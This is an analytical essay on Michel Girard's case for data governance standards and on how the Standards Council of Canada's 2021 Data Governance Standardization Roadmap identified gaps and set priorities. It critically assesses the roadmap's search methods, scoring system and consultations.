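# Michel Girard on Data Governance Standards and Canada's Standardization Roadmap

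## Michel Girard and Canada's standards system

Michel Girard is a Canadian specialist in technical standards, the documents in which industries and governments agree how products, services and systems should work. His subject is data governance, the rules, roles and controls under which organizations collect, store, share, use and dispose of data. He argues that organizations will not share data with one another, or trust the results that big data analytics and artificial intelligence (AI) produce from those data, until they have standards for collecting, describing and exchanging them. In December 2018 he proposed that Canada set up a collaborative to work out which standards it needed. The Standards Council of Canada, the national standards body, announced one within six months and published the group's work in June 2021 as the *Canadian Data Governance Standardization Roadmap*, which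 makes 35 recommendations. Girard sat on the steering committee.

### Standards and how they become binding

The Standards Council of Canada defines a standard as a document that gives agreed rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity or its results. A standard is not binding by itself.

A standards development organization convenes committees to write and maintain standards. For electrical outlets, a committee of manufacturers, safety experts, regulators and consumers decides what an outlet must withstand and what plug it must take. The standard is voluntary at first, but a manufacturer that wants buyers and inspectors to accept its outlets sends samples to a certification body, which tests them against the standard and lets the manufacturer put a mark on the models that pass. Checking against a standard, whether by test, audit or certification, is called conformity assessment.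 A province can then cite the standard in a regulation, or cite an electrical code that itself cites the standard, which makes it illegal for an electrician to install a non-compliant outlet. This is called incorporation by reference, and it lets the regulator rely on the committee's expertise instead of writing its own requirements for outlets.

Canadian governments often refer to standards in their regulations. Girard (2023), in *Enhancing Compliance with Privacy Legislation through Standardization*, cites a Standards Council count of 6,073 references to standards and safety codes in federal, provincial and territorial regulations in 2020. At a seminar for public servants that year, transcribed in the Canada School of Public Service's *The New Economy Series* (2020), he said the federal government was probably using 1,400 different standards. He thought the total would reach tens of thousands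 if it included everything that the building and electrical codes bring in. He also advised the regulators in the audience to use "ambulatory" references, which apply to each new edition of a standard as it comes out. A regulation that cites one fixed edition continues to require it even after the committee has published a newer one.

Canada has already turned a voluntary data standard into law once. In the 1990s the Canadian Standards Association (CSA) convened a privacy committee, where staff from the federal and Ontario privacy offices worked alongside industry and consumers. As Girard recounts, the committee published a Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information in March 1996, with ten principles for collecting, using, disclosing and protecting personal information. The code was voluntary, but Parliament then wrote it into a schedule of the Personal Information Protection and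 Electronic Documents Act of 2000, and companies had to comply.

### What the Standards Council does and what it leaves to others

The Standards Council represents Canada in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It accredits the organizations that write standards in Canada and the bodies that certify products against them, but it does not write standards itself. Marta Janczarski, its specialist for AI and big data, told the Canada School of Public Service audience in 2020 that the council had accredited 12 standards development organizations, in fields from plumbing to health care delivery.

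Those organizations draft the standards under rules that the council sets. According to Girard, an organization first notifies the council of its proposal and must show that no international standard already covers the subject, that the new standard would bring a net benefit and that some stakeholder group wants it. It then forms a technical committee, generally of 16 to 32 people, balanced among industry, regulators, academic or technical experts and consumer representatives. The committee often starts from a text that one of the stakeholders has supplied. When the draft is ready, the organization posts it for public review, and the committee must accept or reject every comment and record the decision. In the final ballot, at least one member of each stakeholder group must approve the standard, so industry cannot pass it if every consumer representative votes no. The document then returns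 to the council, which can approve it as a National Standard of Canada. The committee continues afterwards because it must reaffirm, revise or withdraw the standard every five years.

Many of Canada's national standards began as international ones. According to Janczarski's slides at the Canada School of Public Service, the council approved 435 national standards in the 2019–20 fiscal year, of which 284 were adoptions of international standards. In 2012–13 it approved 143, of which 98 were adoptions, so output tripled while the adopted share stayed at about two-thirds. Canadians may have helped write the adopted standards, since they sit on the international committees, but the size of that share explains why Girard keeps asking when Canada can safely be a "standards taker" and when it has to write the standard itself.

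### Girard's career

Girard holds a doctorate in history from the University of Ottawa and came to standards through the federal civil service. According to the Wilson Center's short biography, *Michel Girard*, he worked at Environment Canada, Agriculture Canada and the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency, and directed the CSA's Ottawa office. From 2009 to 2018 he worked at the Standards Council, where he was vice-president for strategy. He led its Standards and Innovation program and a project that monitored the use of standards in Canadian regulations, and he managed the negotiation of the standardization clauses in Canada's trade agreement with the European Union.

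He then became a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. He still held that position in September 2023, when CIGI published his paper on privacy, in which he asks for a new advisory body through which privacy commissioners could tell standards organizations what they need. *Michel Girard*, his author page in the online policy library APO, lists this paper along with another paper and a brief in which he calls for a Data Standards Task Force, an international body that would write the standards for data to circulate freely among participating countries.

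The Standards Council of Canada lists Girard on the steering committee of the Canadian Data Governance Standardization Collaborative, in the academic category, and as co-chair of its Working Group 2, on data collection, organization and grading. His co-chair was Eric Rancourt, a director general at Statistics Canada. The Collaborative had more than 220 members from industry, governments, civil society, universities and standards organizations.

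### The brief of December 2018

Girard (2018) made his proposal in *Canada Needs Standards to Support Big Data Analytics*, a short policy brief for CIGI. He wrote that Canada had "virtually no institutional capacity" to develop standards for information and communication technology (ICT). As evidence, he said that Canadian ICT companies had for decades adapted to rules that large technology firms set through private consortia led from the United States and through open-source platforms. Canada had no body able to develop national positions and standards for the sector until the CIO Strategy Council, an organization of chief information officers, created a standards consortium earlier in 2018. Girard expected Canadian companies to end up adapting to others' rules for big data too unless Canada acted.

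As a remedy, Girard proposed a standards collaborative whose sole task would be to draw up a roadmap of the standards that big data analytics would need. He wanted those standards to cover definitions, systems architecture, and the ownership, grading, pooling, storage and disposal of data, and to set privacy requirements.

Girard made his claim about capacity with inside knowledge of the system, having just spent nine years at the body that accredits its members. Two years later, in a slide for the Canada School of Public Service, he put the number of bodies writing ICT standards and specifications at more than 200, with only one based in Canada. Because this figure counts organizations by where they have their offices, it leaves out Canadians who write standards in committees that meet elsewhere. At the same seminar, Janczarski reported that a Canadian was leading the working group on foundational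 standards in the international committee on AI, and that Canada had proposed ISO 42001, the international standard for AI management systems.

Even the count of one looks low. The Collaborative's members included a project manager for ICT standards from CSA Group, as the CSA is now called, and the 1996 privacy code was a Canadian standard for handling data. "Virtually none" is accurate if it means that Canada had no domestic body working mainly on digital standards, but it understates Canadian expertise.

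### From the brief to the roadmap

According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government decisions on digital policy, the federal government announced its Digital Charter on 21 May 2019, and the Standards Council announced the Collaborative on 30 May as part of carrying it out. The Charter is a statement of ten principles for the digital economy. According to the database's summary of the second announcement, *Establishment of Data Governance Standardization Collaborative*, the Collaborative's job was to articulate needs, propose coordinated work and keep organizations from duplicating one another's efforts. Like the Council, it would not write standards.

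Its co-chairs, Canada's chief statistician Anil Arora and the AI policy specialist Philip Dawson, asked for a roadmap by the end of 2020. The pandemic disrupted that schedule, the working groups met online, and the council published the roadmap on 28 June 2021. The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, welcomed it the same day in a Government of Canada news release, *Minister Champagne marks the launch of the Canadian Data Governance Standardization Collaborative* (2021), which also mentions $8.4 million over five years for the council to continue the work.

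Girard asked for a collaborative and a roadmap in his brief, and Canada got both, but the official accounts do not credit the brief. The Standards Council of Canada and the Government of Canada both present the Collaborative as a response to the Digital Charter, and neither mentions the brief in its account of the group's origins.

The shared vocabulary is weak evidence of Girard's influence, because both words were already in use. The Standards Council of Canada says it took its methodology and mechanisms from the American National Standards Institute, which had spent 15 years developing them and calls its own groups "standardization collaboratives". Girard, a former vice-president of the council, would probably have known the format. He may have been recommending something his old colleagues were already considering. The nine days between the Charter and the announcement suggest that somebody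 had planned it beforehand, but it is unknown whether the planners had read Girard.

Others were also calling for new standards. A month before Girard's brief came out, Keith Jansa of the CIO Strategy Council, which Girard had singled out, called for standards on AI and big data in *Feds face test in developing ethical standards for AI use* (Jansa, 2018). In September 2018, the agri-food report from the government's Economic Strategy Tables, six panels of business and other leaders, recommended new standards so that farmers, processors and software vendors could share data. The Mowat Centre's *Exploring the Role of Standards for Data Governance, Artificial Intelligence and Emerging* (2019), a University of Toronto report, identifies openings for standards in all three fields. It is dated 31 May 2019, one day after the announcement, so work on it must have begun well before then.

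The best evidence of Girard's influence is the Collaborative's structure. In *Standards for the Digital Economy*, Girard (2019) split the handling of data between organizations into three stages. His headings for them match the titles of three of the Collaborative's four working groups almost word for word, including "Data Analytics, Solutions and Commercialization". This is hardly a coincidence, but he published this second brief in September 2019, about three months after the council had announced the Collaborative, so either could have borrowed from the other. The brief does not settle the question. In it, Girard cites his 2018 brief for a general point about the purpose of standards, does not mention the Collaborative, and suggests that the CIO Strategy Council or another accredited organization start on the standards.

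It is plausible that Girard helped to shape how the Collaborative divided its work, but there is no direct evidence that his brief caused anyone to create it. He joined the steering committee later, and the council might have invited him because it had taken up his idea, or only because he was a former executive who knew the subject.

Girard co-chaired one of the Collaborative's four working groups, but that does not make the roadmap a statement of his opinions. The Standards Council of Canada describes the document as a consensus of those who actively took part, and warns that it does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual or organization among them. Evidence that he agrees with the Collaborative has to come from what he published under his own name.

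## Girard's case for data standards

Girard makes his general argument in a paper for CIGI, *Big data analytics need standards to thrive*. He first says that organizations that want to combine their data need common definitions, common methods of measurement, and a common ontology, which is a formal account of the things the data describe and how those things relate. Next he wants agreement on the ethics of big data, including what nobody should do with it, and finally testing and certification programs. The order makes sense, since a certification body cannot check whether a data set is accurate until its users have agreed on what it measures.

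Girard expects inaction to worsen threats to security, fundamental rights and democracy, and thinks it could cause failures in engineering and infrastructure. Governments would then step in, and companies would face a patchwork of regulations, reviews and permits. He infers this from the history of earlier disruptive technologies, but that precedent is too weak a basis for calling the worsening of threats "guaranteed", as he does. State intervention is also not a failure in itself, since Canada's privacy code of 1996 bound companies only because Parliament put it into law. Girard's worry is more convincing if it is that governments would legislate before anyone had worked out rules they could cite.

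His 2018 brief makes the argument in economic terms. Girard writes that most data owners will not share their data until there are verifiable and enforceable rules on consent, ownership, storage and disposal. The large technology firms don't need this sharing because their own platforms supply them with data. In 2019 Girard added that most data analytics in Canada took place inside single organizations, and that the risks deterred even branches of the same organization from sharing data with each other.

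Much of his case rests on this premise, and he gives no figures for it. *How CPAs can thrive in the data-driven economy*, an article from the provincial accountants' body CPA Alberta, contains the same claim in almost the same words as Girard's brief, so it is not independent confirmation. Girard has better support in a 2018 report he quotes from the agri-food panel of the Economic Strategy Tables, which found that food businesses were collecting large amounts of data but storing them in different formats and on different platforms, and that this held back shared platforms. The finding is evidence of a technical obstacle, but it does not show that farmers and processors would share their data if the formats matched.

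### The data value chain

In the 2019 brief, Girard proposes data value chains, in which organizations along a supply chain collect, share and analyse data. He takes his example from the agri-food panel, which saw an opportunity to put sensors on the infrastructure that moves and handles food, and to use AI on transport bottlenecks. He draws a hypothetical data value chain on top of the food supply chain, from weather information and farm inputs to sale and waste disposal.

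Companies already in the supply chain would collect much of the data, along with newcomers that have specialized equipment. Weather services and suppliers of farm inputs would contribute data, and farmers would report what they planted, how it grew and what they harvested. Handlers would report how the crop was transported and its quality grade before shipment. Some of these data would be in old paper records, and some would stream from sensors. In *Data Standards Task Force for Digital Cooperation*, Girard (2020) asks for metadata standards to describe them all. The metadata would state what kind of device took a reading and what the data set contains.

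The collecting organizations would then grade the data so that others could judge their quality. They would also tag the data with intellectual property and copyright terms, obtain authorization to release them and set an asking price. Girard expects data engineers to do most of this work. Suppose that two grain handlers each report the moisture of a shipment, one using a sensor that takes a reading every minute and the other using a sample that a worker takes once a day. A buyer could not tell which figures to trust unless both handlers described their methods in the same way.

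Girard does not propose a grading scale or say who would audit the grades, although an organization that grades and sells its own data has a reason to inflate the grades. He assigns a further round of quality control to a new kind of body, the data access organization, which would act as an intermediary between data owners and the people who want to analyse their data. "Data controllers" would run it. Girard uses this term for a profession, while European privacy law uses it for whoever decides why and how to process personal data.

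A data access organization could pool the data in one place, such as a data trust, or leave them where they are and give users access based on their credentials. Either way it would integrate the data sets, clean and aggregate them to meet privacy rules, decide where to store them and for how long, and monitor who used them. Analysts could then query the combined data under known conditions.

Girard wants standards that describe the methods of access and set performance requirements for application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which one program requests data from another. In 2019 he cited a count of more than 450 platforms for internet-connected devices. If a farmer, a grain elevator, a railway, a port, a processor and a retailer each had their own interface, they could need up to 15 links, one for each pair. With a common interface, each would build only one. Conflicting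 terms of use would be as much of an obstacle as incompatible software. If the railway allowed others to reuse its data and the farmer did not, nobody could pass on the combined data without breaking the farmer's terms.

Supply chain companies, governments, universities, consultants and small AI firms would take part in the analysis. They could work together in a shared laboratory or negotiate access to the data separately. The supply chain companies would tell the AI specialists which problems were most urgent, advise them on data quality and test solutions as they emerged. In the food example, analysts might combine harvest reports with sensor readings from elevators and rail lines to predict where grain was about to pile up. A railway could then send its cars there early.

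Girard wants standards at this point to ensure that algorithms respect regulations and ethical guidelines and that people trust them. He is vaguer here than on collection, and does not say what an algorithm would have to do to meet them. The lack of a common test would matter to the railway, because two developers might each offer it a forecast with 95 percent accuracy when one had tested its model on a new harvest and the other on its training data.

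Girard wrote in 2019 that Canada did not yet have data value chains that cut across organizations. He suggested pilot projects and wanted the members of the Economic Strategy Tables to say whether his model was adequate. The food example therefore helps identify which standards such a chain would need, but it does not show whether companies would build the chain once those standards existed.

### Technical and governance standards

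Some of the rules in the food example let computers exchange data, and others govern what people may do with the data afterwards. Girard calls the first kind interoperability standards and the second governance standards. An interoperability standard could let a grain elevator's computer send its stock levels to a railway. A governance standard would cover whether the railway may use those figures to raise its freight rates. It would also cover ownership, privacy and responsibility for mistakes.

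Girard did not always separate interoperability from data governance. In 2019 he listed it as one of nine "data governance themes". The others were ownership; data quality and valuation; safe use; trustworthiness; cyber security; data sovereignty and residency; professional credentials and accountability; and privacy, human rights and digital identity. By August 2020 he had moved interoperability out of the list, and his proposed Data Standards Task Force would have had one mandate for interoperability and another for governance.

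The later version is better because people have to settle the two kinds of question differently. Engineers can test whether data pass intact between two systems. ANSI's *Big Data Update* (2020) describes a technical example, the ISO/IEC 20547 series, which gives organizations a common reference architecture so that their big data systems can work together. But no test can establish how long a company should keep its customers' records. People with conflicting interests have to negotiate that, and Girard expects governments to frame many such questions in law. He would have committees from government, industry, civil society and universities write the underlying standards, because he thinks regulators cannot keep up with the technology.

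Both kinds depend on the common vocabulary that Girard begins with. He points out that industries developed their terms separately, sometimes over decades, and now exchange data with one another. If a farmer uses "harvest date" to mean the day a crop is cut and a grain elevator uses it to mean the day the crop is delivered, their systems can exchange the date without error and still mislead people who use it.

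### A standard for corporate data policies

*Helping Organizations Master Data Governance* (Girard, 2020), published eleven months after the brief on value chains, focuses on data governance inside a single organization. Girard writes that many data projects fail because staff are not equipped for tasks such as grading and labelling data, managing access rights or getting new insights from AI. He also raises ethics, bias and the secondary use of data, meaning use for a purpose other than the original one. He proposes a data governance standard to guide organizations in implementing a corporate data policy.

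In his other brief that month, Girard asked how an organization should collect and distribute the right data at the right time, deal with ownership and copyright, and treat personal information. He also asked what rules it should follow on where to store data and how to route it, and which uses of automated decision systems are acceptable.

Girard was advising the national accountants' body, CPA Canada, on data governance at the time, and an unsigned article on its website, *Corporate data policy and its elements*, gives an idea of what such a policy could contain. Four of the article's five core questions match Girard's nearly word for word. One heading refers to data ownership and "internet protocol", apparently because somebody misread "IP", Girard's abbreviation for intellectual property.

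The article divides a policy into eleven elements. The organization first states the policy's objective and scope, including whether it covers personnel records and archived data, and makes someone accountable, typically a chief data officer. It then sets rules for data ownership and licensing, collection, access and disposal, and for the countries where it may keep data. Separate elements cover AI, privacy and ethics, and the chief executive and board approve the policy. CPA Canada advises organizations to write the policy before any data strategy, because a strategy is hard to carry out when staff do not know what the organization expects of them. The list is not Girard's, but it is probably close to what he had in mind.

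Girard justified a new standard by claiming that none existed to help organizations introduce data policies on "ethics, transparency and trust" along a value chain. Yet three months earlier the CIO Strategy Council had published CAN/CIOSC 100-2, a national standard on third-party access to data. Lowey (2020) reports in *New national standard for data governance published* that the standard sets minimum requirements and privacy controls for organizations of every type, and covers risk management, access control and confidentiality. Keith Jansa, the council's executive director, said it would help organizations create a "trust environment". The council had already published a standard on the ethical design and use of automated decision systems, and a third, on the protection of digital assets, was awaiting approval. Girard almost certainly knew about these, because he was contributing to the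 council's standards work at the time.

ISO and IEC published the older standard, ISO/IEC 38505-1, in 2017 as guidance for boards and other governing bodies. It takes the principles of an earlier standard on governing information technology and applies them to data. It covers all of an organization's data, as Girard wanted, but it gives directors principles rather than requirements that an auditor could check. The roadmap lists both this standard and the CAN/CIOSC 100 series.

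Girard's claim therefore holds only on a narrow reading. None of these documents told a company how to write a single policy covering ethics, transparency and trust across a chain of partners. But organizations did have standards on ethics and on trust, which a reader would not learn from his brief. A better argument would have been that the general guidance was not specific enough. The Mowat Centre had made this point in 2019 about "privacy by design" and "security by design", useful principles whose meaning for business practice still needed to be explained. A practical guide to the existing standards might have met part of that need more cheaply than a new standard.

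### Objections to setting standards early

Girard wants work on standards to start well before a technology matures. He told the Canada School of Public Service audience that if regulators are considering a new technology and find no standard for it, "there is a problem". *It's time to establish big data standards*, an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, also supports standards but argues that the industry can usefully set them because the tools for streaming, storing and querying data have matured. By that reasoning, a committee that starts too soon may standardize the wrong thing.

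At the same seminar, Girard gave a good reason for caution. He said that once a committee publishes a first edition, "the die is cast". By then the committee has settled intellectual property, interoperability and the minimum requirements for quality and safety, and later editions very rarely overturn those decisions. Economists call this lock-in. Girard concludes that Canadians should be on the committee from the start. That is sound advice if the committee is going to write the standard anyway, but it doesn't settle whether the committee should wait.

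Girard cites electrical safety as one precedent. In testimony to a House of Commons committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he said the aim was to set clear requirements that make new technologies safe to use, not to prohibit them, and that regulators had used standards since the Canadian electrical code of 1927. By then, Canadian cities had had electric light for about four decades, so the precedent supports the case for waiting better than it supports his own, although waiting that long also means accepting accidents in the meantime.

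Girard largely accepts the objection that rules on data age quickly. Traditional bodies take two or three years to write a standard and review it every five years, which he considers too slow for digital technology. He wants "evergreen" standards that committees update continually, and suggests giving preference to organizations that commit to them. In an article for *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, Girard (2020) also favours machine-readable standards, which software can process directly.

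Girard's best evidence that standards can be revised frequently is the case of garage door openers. He told the Canada School of Public Service audience that one standards body issued 11 versions of its standard for them in five years, as people hacked the devices and doors hit people, and that certification bodies were willing to recertify the products. That pace is hard to reconcile with "the die is cast" unless the revisions left the standard's foundations unchanged. Somebody also has to pay for each recertification, and a small manufacturer has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Jansa's approach at the same seminar was to write standards that specify an outcome and leave the method open, which should reduce the need for revision.

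Girard argues that standards help small firms. Without them, he said, large integrated firms control a whole chain, while a small firm that knows the common specification can make one component and sell it around the world. This is persuasive for technical standards, but governance standards are different. A company with ten employees has to write the policy, assign the responsibilities and perhaps pay an auditor, and complying does not let its product connect to anything new. CPA Canada notes that most Canadian organizations are small or mid-sized with limited resources, and says that a data policy need not be detailed. The CIO Strategy Council gives its standards away, but the price of a standard is a small part of the cost of complying with it.

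Small firms may not be able to ignore a voluntary standard either. Jansa told the Canada School of Public Service audience that he thinks of such standards as "quasi-mandatory", because a lawyer can point to one in court as best practice and ask why the defendant did not follow it. In the 2019 brief, Girard asks for standards that both small and large organizations can manage, but he does not say whether small organizations should have lighter requirements.

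Large firms might also shape the standards to suit themselves. Girard's own account makes this likely, because he told the seminar that standards are "not neutral" and reflect the views of those who invest time and expertise in writing them. His reply is that large firms already have the advantage. *Common standards could help Canada's AI sector grow*, from the privacy association IAPP, summarizes his op-ed in *The Globe and Mail*, where he argues that Canadian AI start-ups are searching for data while large technology companies use their resources to gather their own. He wants governments, industry and other stakeholders to work together to develop open standards for each sector.

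An open committee still favours firms that can spare an employee to sit on it. The Standards Council runs programs that help Canadian companies take part. Marta Janczarski told the Canada School of Public Service audience that more than 350 new participants had joined the standards system since 2018. They came from industry, government and universities, and she did not say how many worked for small firms.

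## How the roadmap searched for gaps and what it found

Girard says that important data standards are missing, a claim that can be checked against a catalogue of published standards. The Collaborative's working groups did roughly that in 2020. According to the Standards Council of Canada, members first wrote 821 notes on problems and opportunities and sorted them into 53 issues. They then merged ten issues, added six and set aside 14 that seemed unclear or less pressing, which left 35.

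Ten issues went to a group on the foundations of data governance, such as privacy, cybersecurity and accountability. The other three groups follow the stages in Girard's 2019 brief. His own group, on collection, organization and grading, took eight issues. The group on access, sharing and retention took 11, and the group on analytics, solutions and commercialization took six. One of those six, "data value chain" (Issue 31), has a misleading title because it refers to pricing data, not to Girard's chain of organizations. The group found little or no guidance on how to value data. This is a problem for Girard because each organization in his chain would set an asking price.

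### The search

Each group proposed keywords for its issues, more than 500 in all. Researchers at the council ran them through a commercial database of standards from more than 200 organizations. They kept only current editions in English or French, and only the original where several countries had adopted the same international standard. The search returned about 25,000 results, which the researchers cut to about 12,000, mainly by removing duplicates. They removed a duplicate only if it came up twice under the same issue. A standard that matched five issues still counts five times, so the number of separate standards must be smaller than 12,000.

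Working group members then sorted the results into four tiers. A Tier 1 standard matched both the keyword and the description of the issue, and seemed likely to resolve it. Tier 2 standards matched in part or could help in writing a better one. Tier 3 standards were useful only in a narrow setting, such as one industry, and Tier 4 standards were irrelevant.

Members judged each standard by its citation and title. They could hardly have read all 12,000 results, but the shortcut led to some strange choices. The Tier 1 list for accountability includes a technical report on performance indicators for drinking water and a standard for bar codes on shipping labels. The list for digital literacy includes a document on how fisheries can use technology to adapt to climate change and three entries for what appears to be the same report on electronic textbooks.

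A reader can spot these mistakes and ignore them. It is harder to spot a useful standard that members threw out because of its dull title, and if they threw out enough of these, their group would report a gap that does not exist. The council's safeguard was to send the sorted lists to the organizations that publish the standards and ask for corrections. Members could also propose documents themselves, which is how ISO/IEC 29184, a standard on online privacy notices and consent, was added to the accountability list.

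The results also aged quickly. The spreadsheet that accompanies the roadmap has June 2020 in its file name, a year before the council published the roadmap, and the council concedes that such a list is out of date the day it appears. A year matters in this field because more than 90 percent of the relevant interoperability standards were at most five years old.

### Gaps, recommendations and priorities

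The council defines a gap as an issue that no published standard, specification or similar document covers. The groups applied this definition loosely. For the certification of data professionals (Issue 2), the search found one Tier 1 document, an introductory guide to privacy standards, and the group still reported a clear gap. That was sensible, because the guide is not a certification standard. For many of the roadmap's gaps, something similar exists but covers only one industry or one part of the problem.

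At the launch, the Government of Canada described the 35 recommendations as a way to address gaps and explore new areas. Every issue received a recommendation whatever the search had found, so the number of recommendations is not the number of gaps. The groups found no definite gap for accountability (Issue 1), no large gap for interoperability (Issue 8) and no gap for data retention (Issue 21).

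The recommendation on interoperability is still reasonable, because the group's complaint was that organizations do not use existing standards, and it proposed promoting harmonization rather than writing more. The recommendation on retention is harder to defend. The group reported good standards on storage limits, disposal, archiving and the right to be forgotten, but still recommended standardizing retention rules. It also remarked that no single standard covers new companies that host other people's data, and if that is a gap, the group was wrong to find "no gaps".

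The Standards Council of Canada worries that the number of digital standards is confusing people, but most of its recommendations would increase that number.

To set priorities, the groups were to score each gap from 1 to 3 on four criteria: how critical the work is, how close it is to completion, how few resources it needs and how much benefit it would bring. Gaps with a total score of 10 to 12 are high priority (action within two years), those with 7 to 9 are medium priority (two to five years), and those with 4 to 6 are low priority (five years or more).

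Two of the four criteria give higher scores to easier work. A project with top marks for urgency and benefit that has not started and would be expensive scores 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8 and ranks medium. A project that is not critical can score 10 and rank high if it is cheap, beneficial and nearly finished. The scoring is a fair way to decide what to do first but a poor guide to what matters most, so a "medium" rating does not necessarily mean that the group thought an issue unimportant.

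| Priority | Issues |
|---|---|
| High | Digital literacy (3), cybersecurity (4), data privacy (6), roles of data actors (9), data collection (11), discoverability (13), manual tagging (15), consent management (19), identity management (22), communication of data analytics (32) |
| High/medium | Authorization for collection and sharing (25), technical elements of AI (30) |
| Medium | Accountability (1), data management governance (5), secondary use (10), metadata (16), data quality (18), data access (20), data sharing (23), trusted intermediaries (24), ontologies (27), AI explainability (33), bias (34), management of AI systems (35) |
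| Medium/low | Certification of professionals (2), trustworthiness and ethics (7), interoperability (8), data linkage (14), data retention (21), lineage (28), portability (29), valuation of data (31) |
| Low | Data systems management (12), organizational data policies (17), encryption (26) |

Ten issues have a split label, which the scoring system cannot produce because every total falls into one band. The gap analysis lists the labels without the scores, so readers cannot tell whether the members disagreed or used their judgement.

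The low rating for organizational data policies is the most relevant to Girard's case, because he had asked for a new standard on them in August 2020. The group he co-chaired found multiple standards on data governance, accountability, data policies and data protection, and left open whether anyone needed a more general one. Its search gave his request little support, though this does not mean he had changed his mind.

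### Data quality

Girard wants organizations to grade their data, and his group looked at what a grade could be based on. Many of the results for data quality (Issue 18) came from ISO 8000, an international standard on the subject, which the group considered a strong foundation even if it does not suit every context. The sources usually define quality by five to ten dimensions, such as accuracy, timeliness, completeness and relevance, but the dimensions vary from source to source. The group asked whether a standard definition was needed and said that, if so, there was a gap.

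The group also warned against rating systems that end in a single score, because users do not all care about the same things. One of the two grain handlers measures moisture with a sensor and has more timely data, but the other's daily sample might be more accurate. A railway planning tomorrow's trains would prefer the sensor data, while a miller would prefer the daily sample, so grading both "B" would help neither user. Girard never proposed a single score, so the warning does not refute him, but it suggests that a useful grade would look more like the "nutrition label" for data that another group mentions.

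Filling in such a label requires examining the data first, a step called data profiling. The group wants profiling to be mandatory because organizations sometimes skip it to save money. It recommended standard frameworks for measuring, verifying and reporting data quality, and gave this recommendation medium priority.

The same group also found gaps in data collection (Issue 11), an earlier stage of the process. One-fifth of the results reached Tier 1 or 2, and most of the best matches dealt with internet-connected devices. General standards were missing for collecting data, for recording the data's attributes and for earlier steps such as checking whether similar data already exist. The group gave this high priority and asked for a standard that covers analog, digital and streaming sources.

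Data linkage (Issue 14) means combining information about a person or entity from two or more sources. It can identify someone whom no single source identifies. Searches on this issue returned more results than on any other, but the vast majority belonged under other issues, which shows that the number of results does not measure how well standards cover a subject. The group concluded that there was an important gap outside the health sector.

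Lineage, the record of everything that has happened to a piece of data, is another weak spot. The group found standards that covered metadata collection well (Issue 16), but none that mentioned lineage. The data-sharing group, which treated lineage as a separate issue (Issue 28), found mostly standards useful only to specific sectors. In Girard's food chain, an analyst who came across an impossible harvest figure would have no common record showing which organization had changed it.

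### Privacy and consent

The search for data privacy standards (Issue 6) returned a large number, many of them relevant, and they covered the health sector especially well. Few dealt with data rights (who controls data and whether they can transfer that control) or stewardship (responsibility for looking after data on behalf of others).

The search found less on secondary use (Issue 10). Most of the relevant standards dealt with who can access the data, and very few dealt with consent. In a case described in the roadmap's annex on Indigenous data, a professor at the University of British Columbia collected more than 800 blood samples from the Nuu-chah-nulth Nation for arthritis research. The professor later used them for over 200 unrelated research reports, including work on migration that undermined the Nation's beliefs about its creation. An access standard would not have prevented this,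 because the professor already had the samples.

The groups found many up-to-date standards on consent management (Issue 19). None of those they reviewed covered ways of enforcing consent throughout the process or machine-to-machine consent, which would apply when one device passes personal data to another without a person present to ask. The group gave this issue high priority and wants standard agreements that cover withdrawing consent and what happens to data an organization has already shared.

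The main privacy recommendation is for Canada to harmonize its privacy and security legislation, specifically on consent, with standards "where appropriate". The roadmap suggests information and privacy commissioners for the work, but neither they nor standards committees can pass laws, so it would fall to Parliament and the provincial legislatures.

The Standards Council of Canada argues that a standard can serve as "soft law" that applies across jurisdictions. That would help a company that wants one consent procedure for every province, but the procedure would still have to satisfy the strictest province's rules. The largest problem the Collaborative found on this issue was in the law, and a new standard could only work around it.

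### Data sharing

The roadmap's best example of a failure to share data comes from the pandemic. Health regions had no standard codes for personal protective equipment, a problem Statistics Canada ran into early on. Canada could deliver equipment to health-care workers but could not specify which type they needed. Girard has this sort of problem in mind when he starts with common definitions. The problem would be the same whether no standard code existed or the regions had failed to adopt one, but a new standard would solve it only in the first case.

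The gaps the groups found in data sharing are mostly about contracts and trust, and the equipment case is little help in judging them. For data sharing, exchange and integration (Issue 23), most of the search results were irrelevant or concerned particular sectors, such as signal transmission for utilities. Common language for data-sharing agreements was missing. The group pointed to Singapore's Trusted Data Sharing Framework, which describes models for sharing between two parties, among several, or through a decentralized arrangement.

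For data access (Issue 20), the relevant standards were broad and did not cover access controls for big data or access for AI. The group wants contracts that both people and software can read, and that still bind the recipient after the data are delivered. A farmer could then let a railway use harvest data but forbid it to pass them on. Such a term is easy to write but hard to enforce on a copy in somebody else's computer. The group lists enforcement among the things to standardize but does not say how to do it.

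Trusted data intermediaries (Issue 24), which hold data or broker access to it on behalf of others, are close to Girard's data access organizations. Very few standards were relevant, and most of those concerned the security of data and metadata. They did not set out what makes an organization trustworthy or how to certify it. The group noted that Canada has no clear definition of the term, so a company could call itself a trusted intermediary without meeting any test. The roadmap gave all three of these issues medium priority.

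The Collaborative also tested its ideas on three use cases: community health data, digital identity and open banking, and digital food supply chains. More than 160 people discussed them in nine sessions between December 2020 and January 2021. An event in the Canada School of Public Service's *Data Governance and Standardization Series* later used the same cases to illustrate the roadmap's themes of data quality, trust and ethics.

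The food sessions partly support Girard's premise that missing rules hold back data sharing. Participants complained of data silos and of rules that differ between jurisdictions. But they also said that companies in the supply chain saw no clear value in joining a digital supply chain, that producers might lack the technical skills, and that incentives or help with costs would be needed. The participants were not a representative sample, but they knew the sector, and standards alone would not solve the problems they described.

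### Explainability and bias in AI

The analytics group found no Tier 1 standard for explaining the results of AI systems (Issue 33) or for identifying and managing bias (Issue 34). Most of the search results used the keywords in some other sense, so the search is weak evidence that no such standards existed. The group did find one Tier 2 standard on trustworthiness that touched on bias. It recommended standards for both issues and gave them medium priority, which meant waiting two to five years for action, even though it warned of very serious consequences.

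### Indigenous engagement

The working groups had no Indigenous representatives, although the executive director of the First Nations Information Governance Centre sat on the steering committee. The Standards Council of Canada hired a consultancy, Firelight, to gather Indigenous views in January and February 2021, a year after the groups had chosen their issues. Thirty-six people completed its online survey, and 12 took part in eight interviews. Nobody from the national and regional Métis organizations that Firelight contacted gave an interview, and only one interviewee worked for an Inuit organization. The survey covered only the ten foundation issues because of a lack of time and money.

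Firelight acknowledges these limits and says its report does not speak for all First Nations, Inuit and Métis. The timing is a bigger problem than the small sample, because other people had already defined the issues that respondents could rate. One interviewee found it "ironic" that First Nations were not driving the process.

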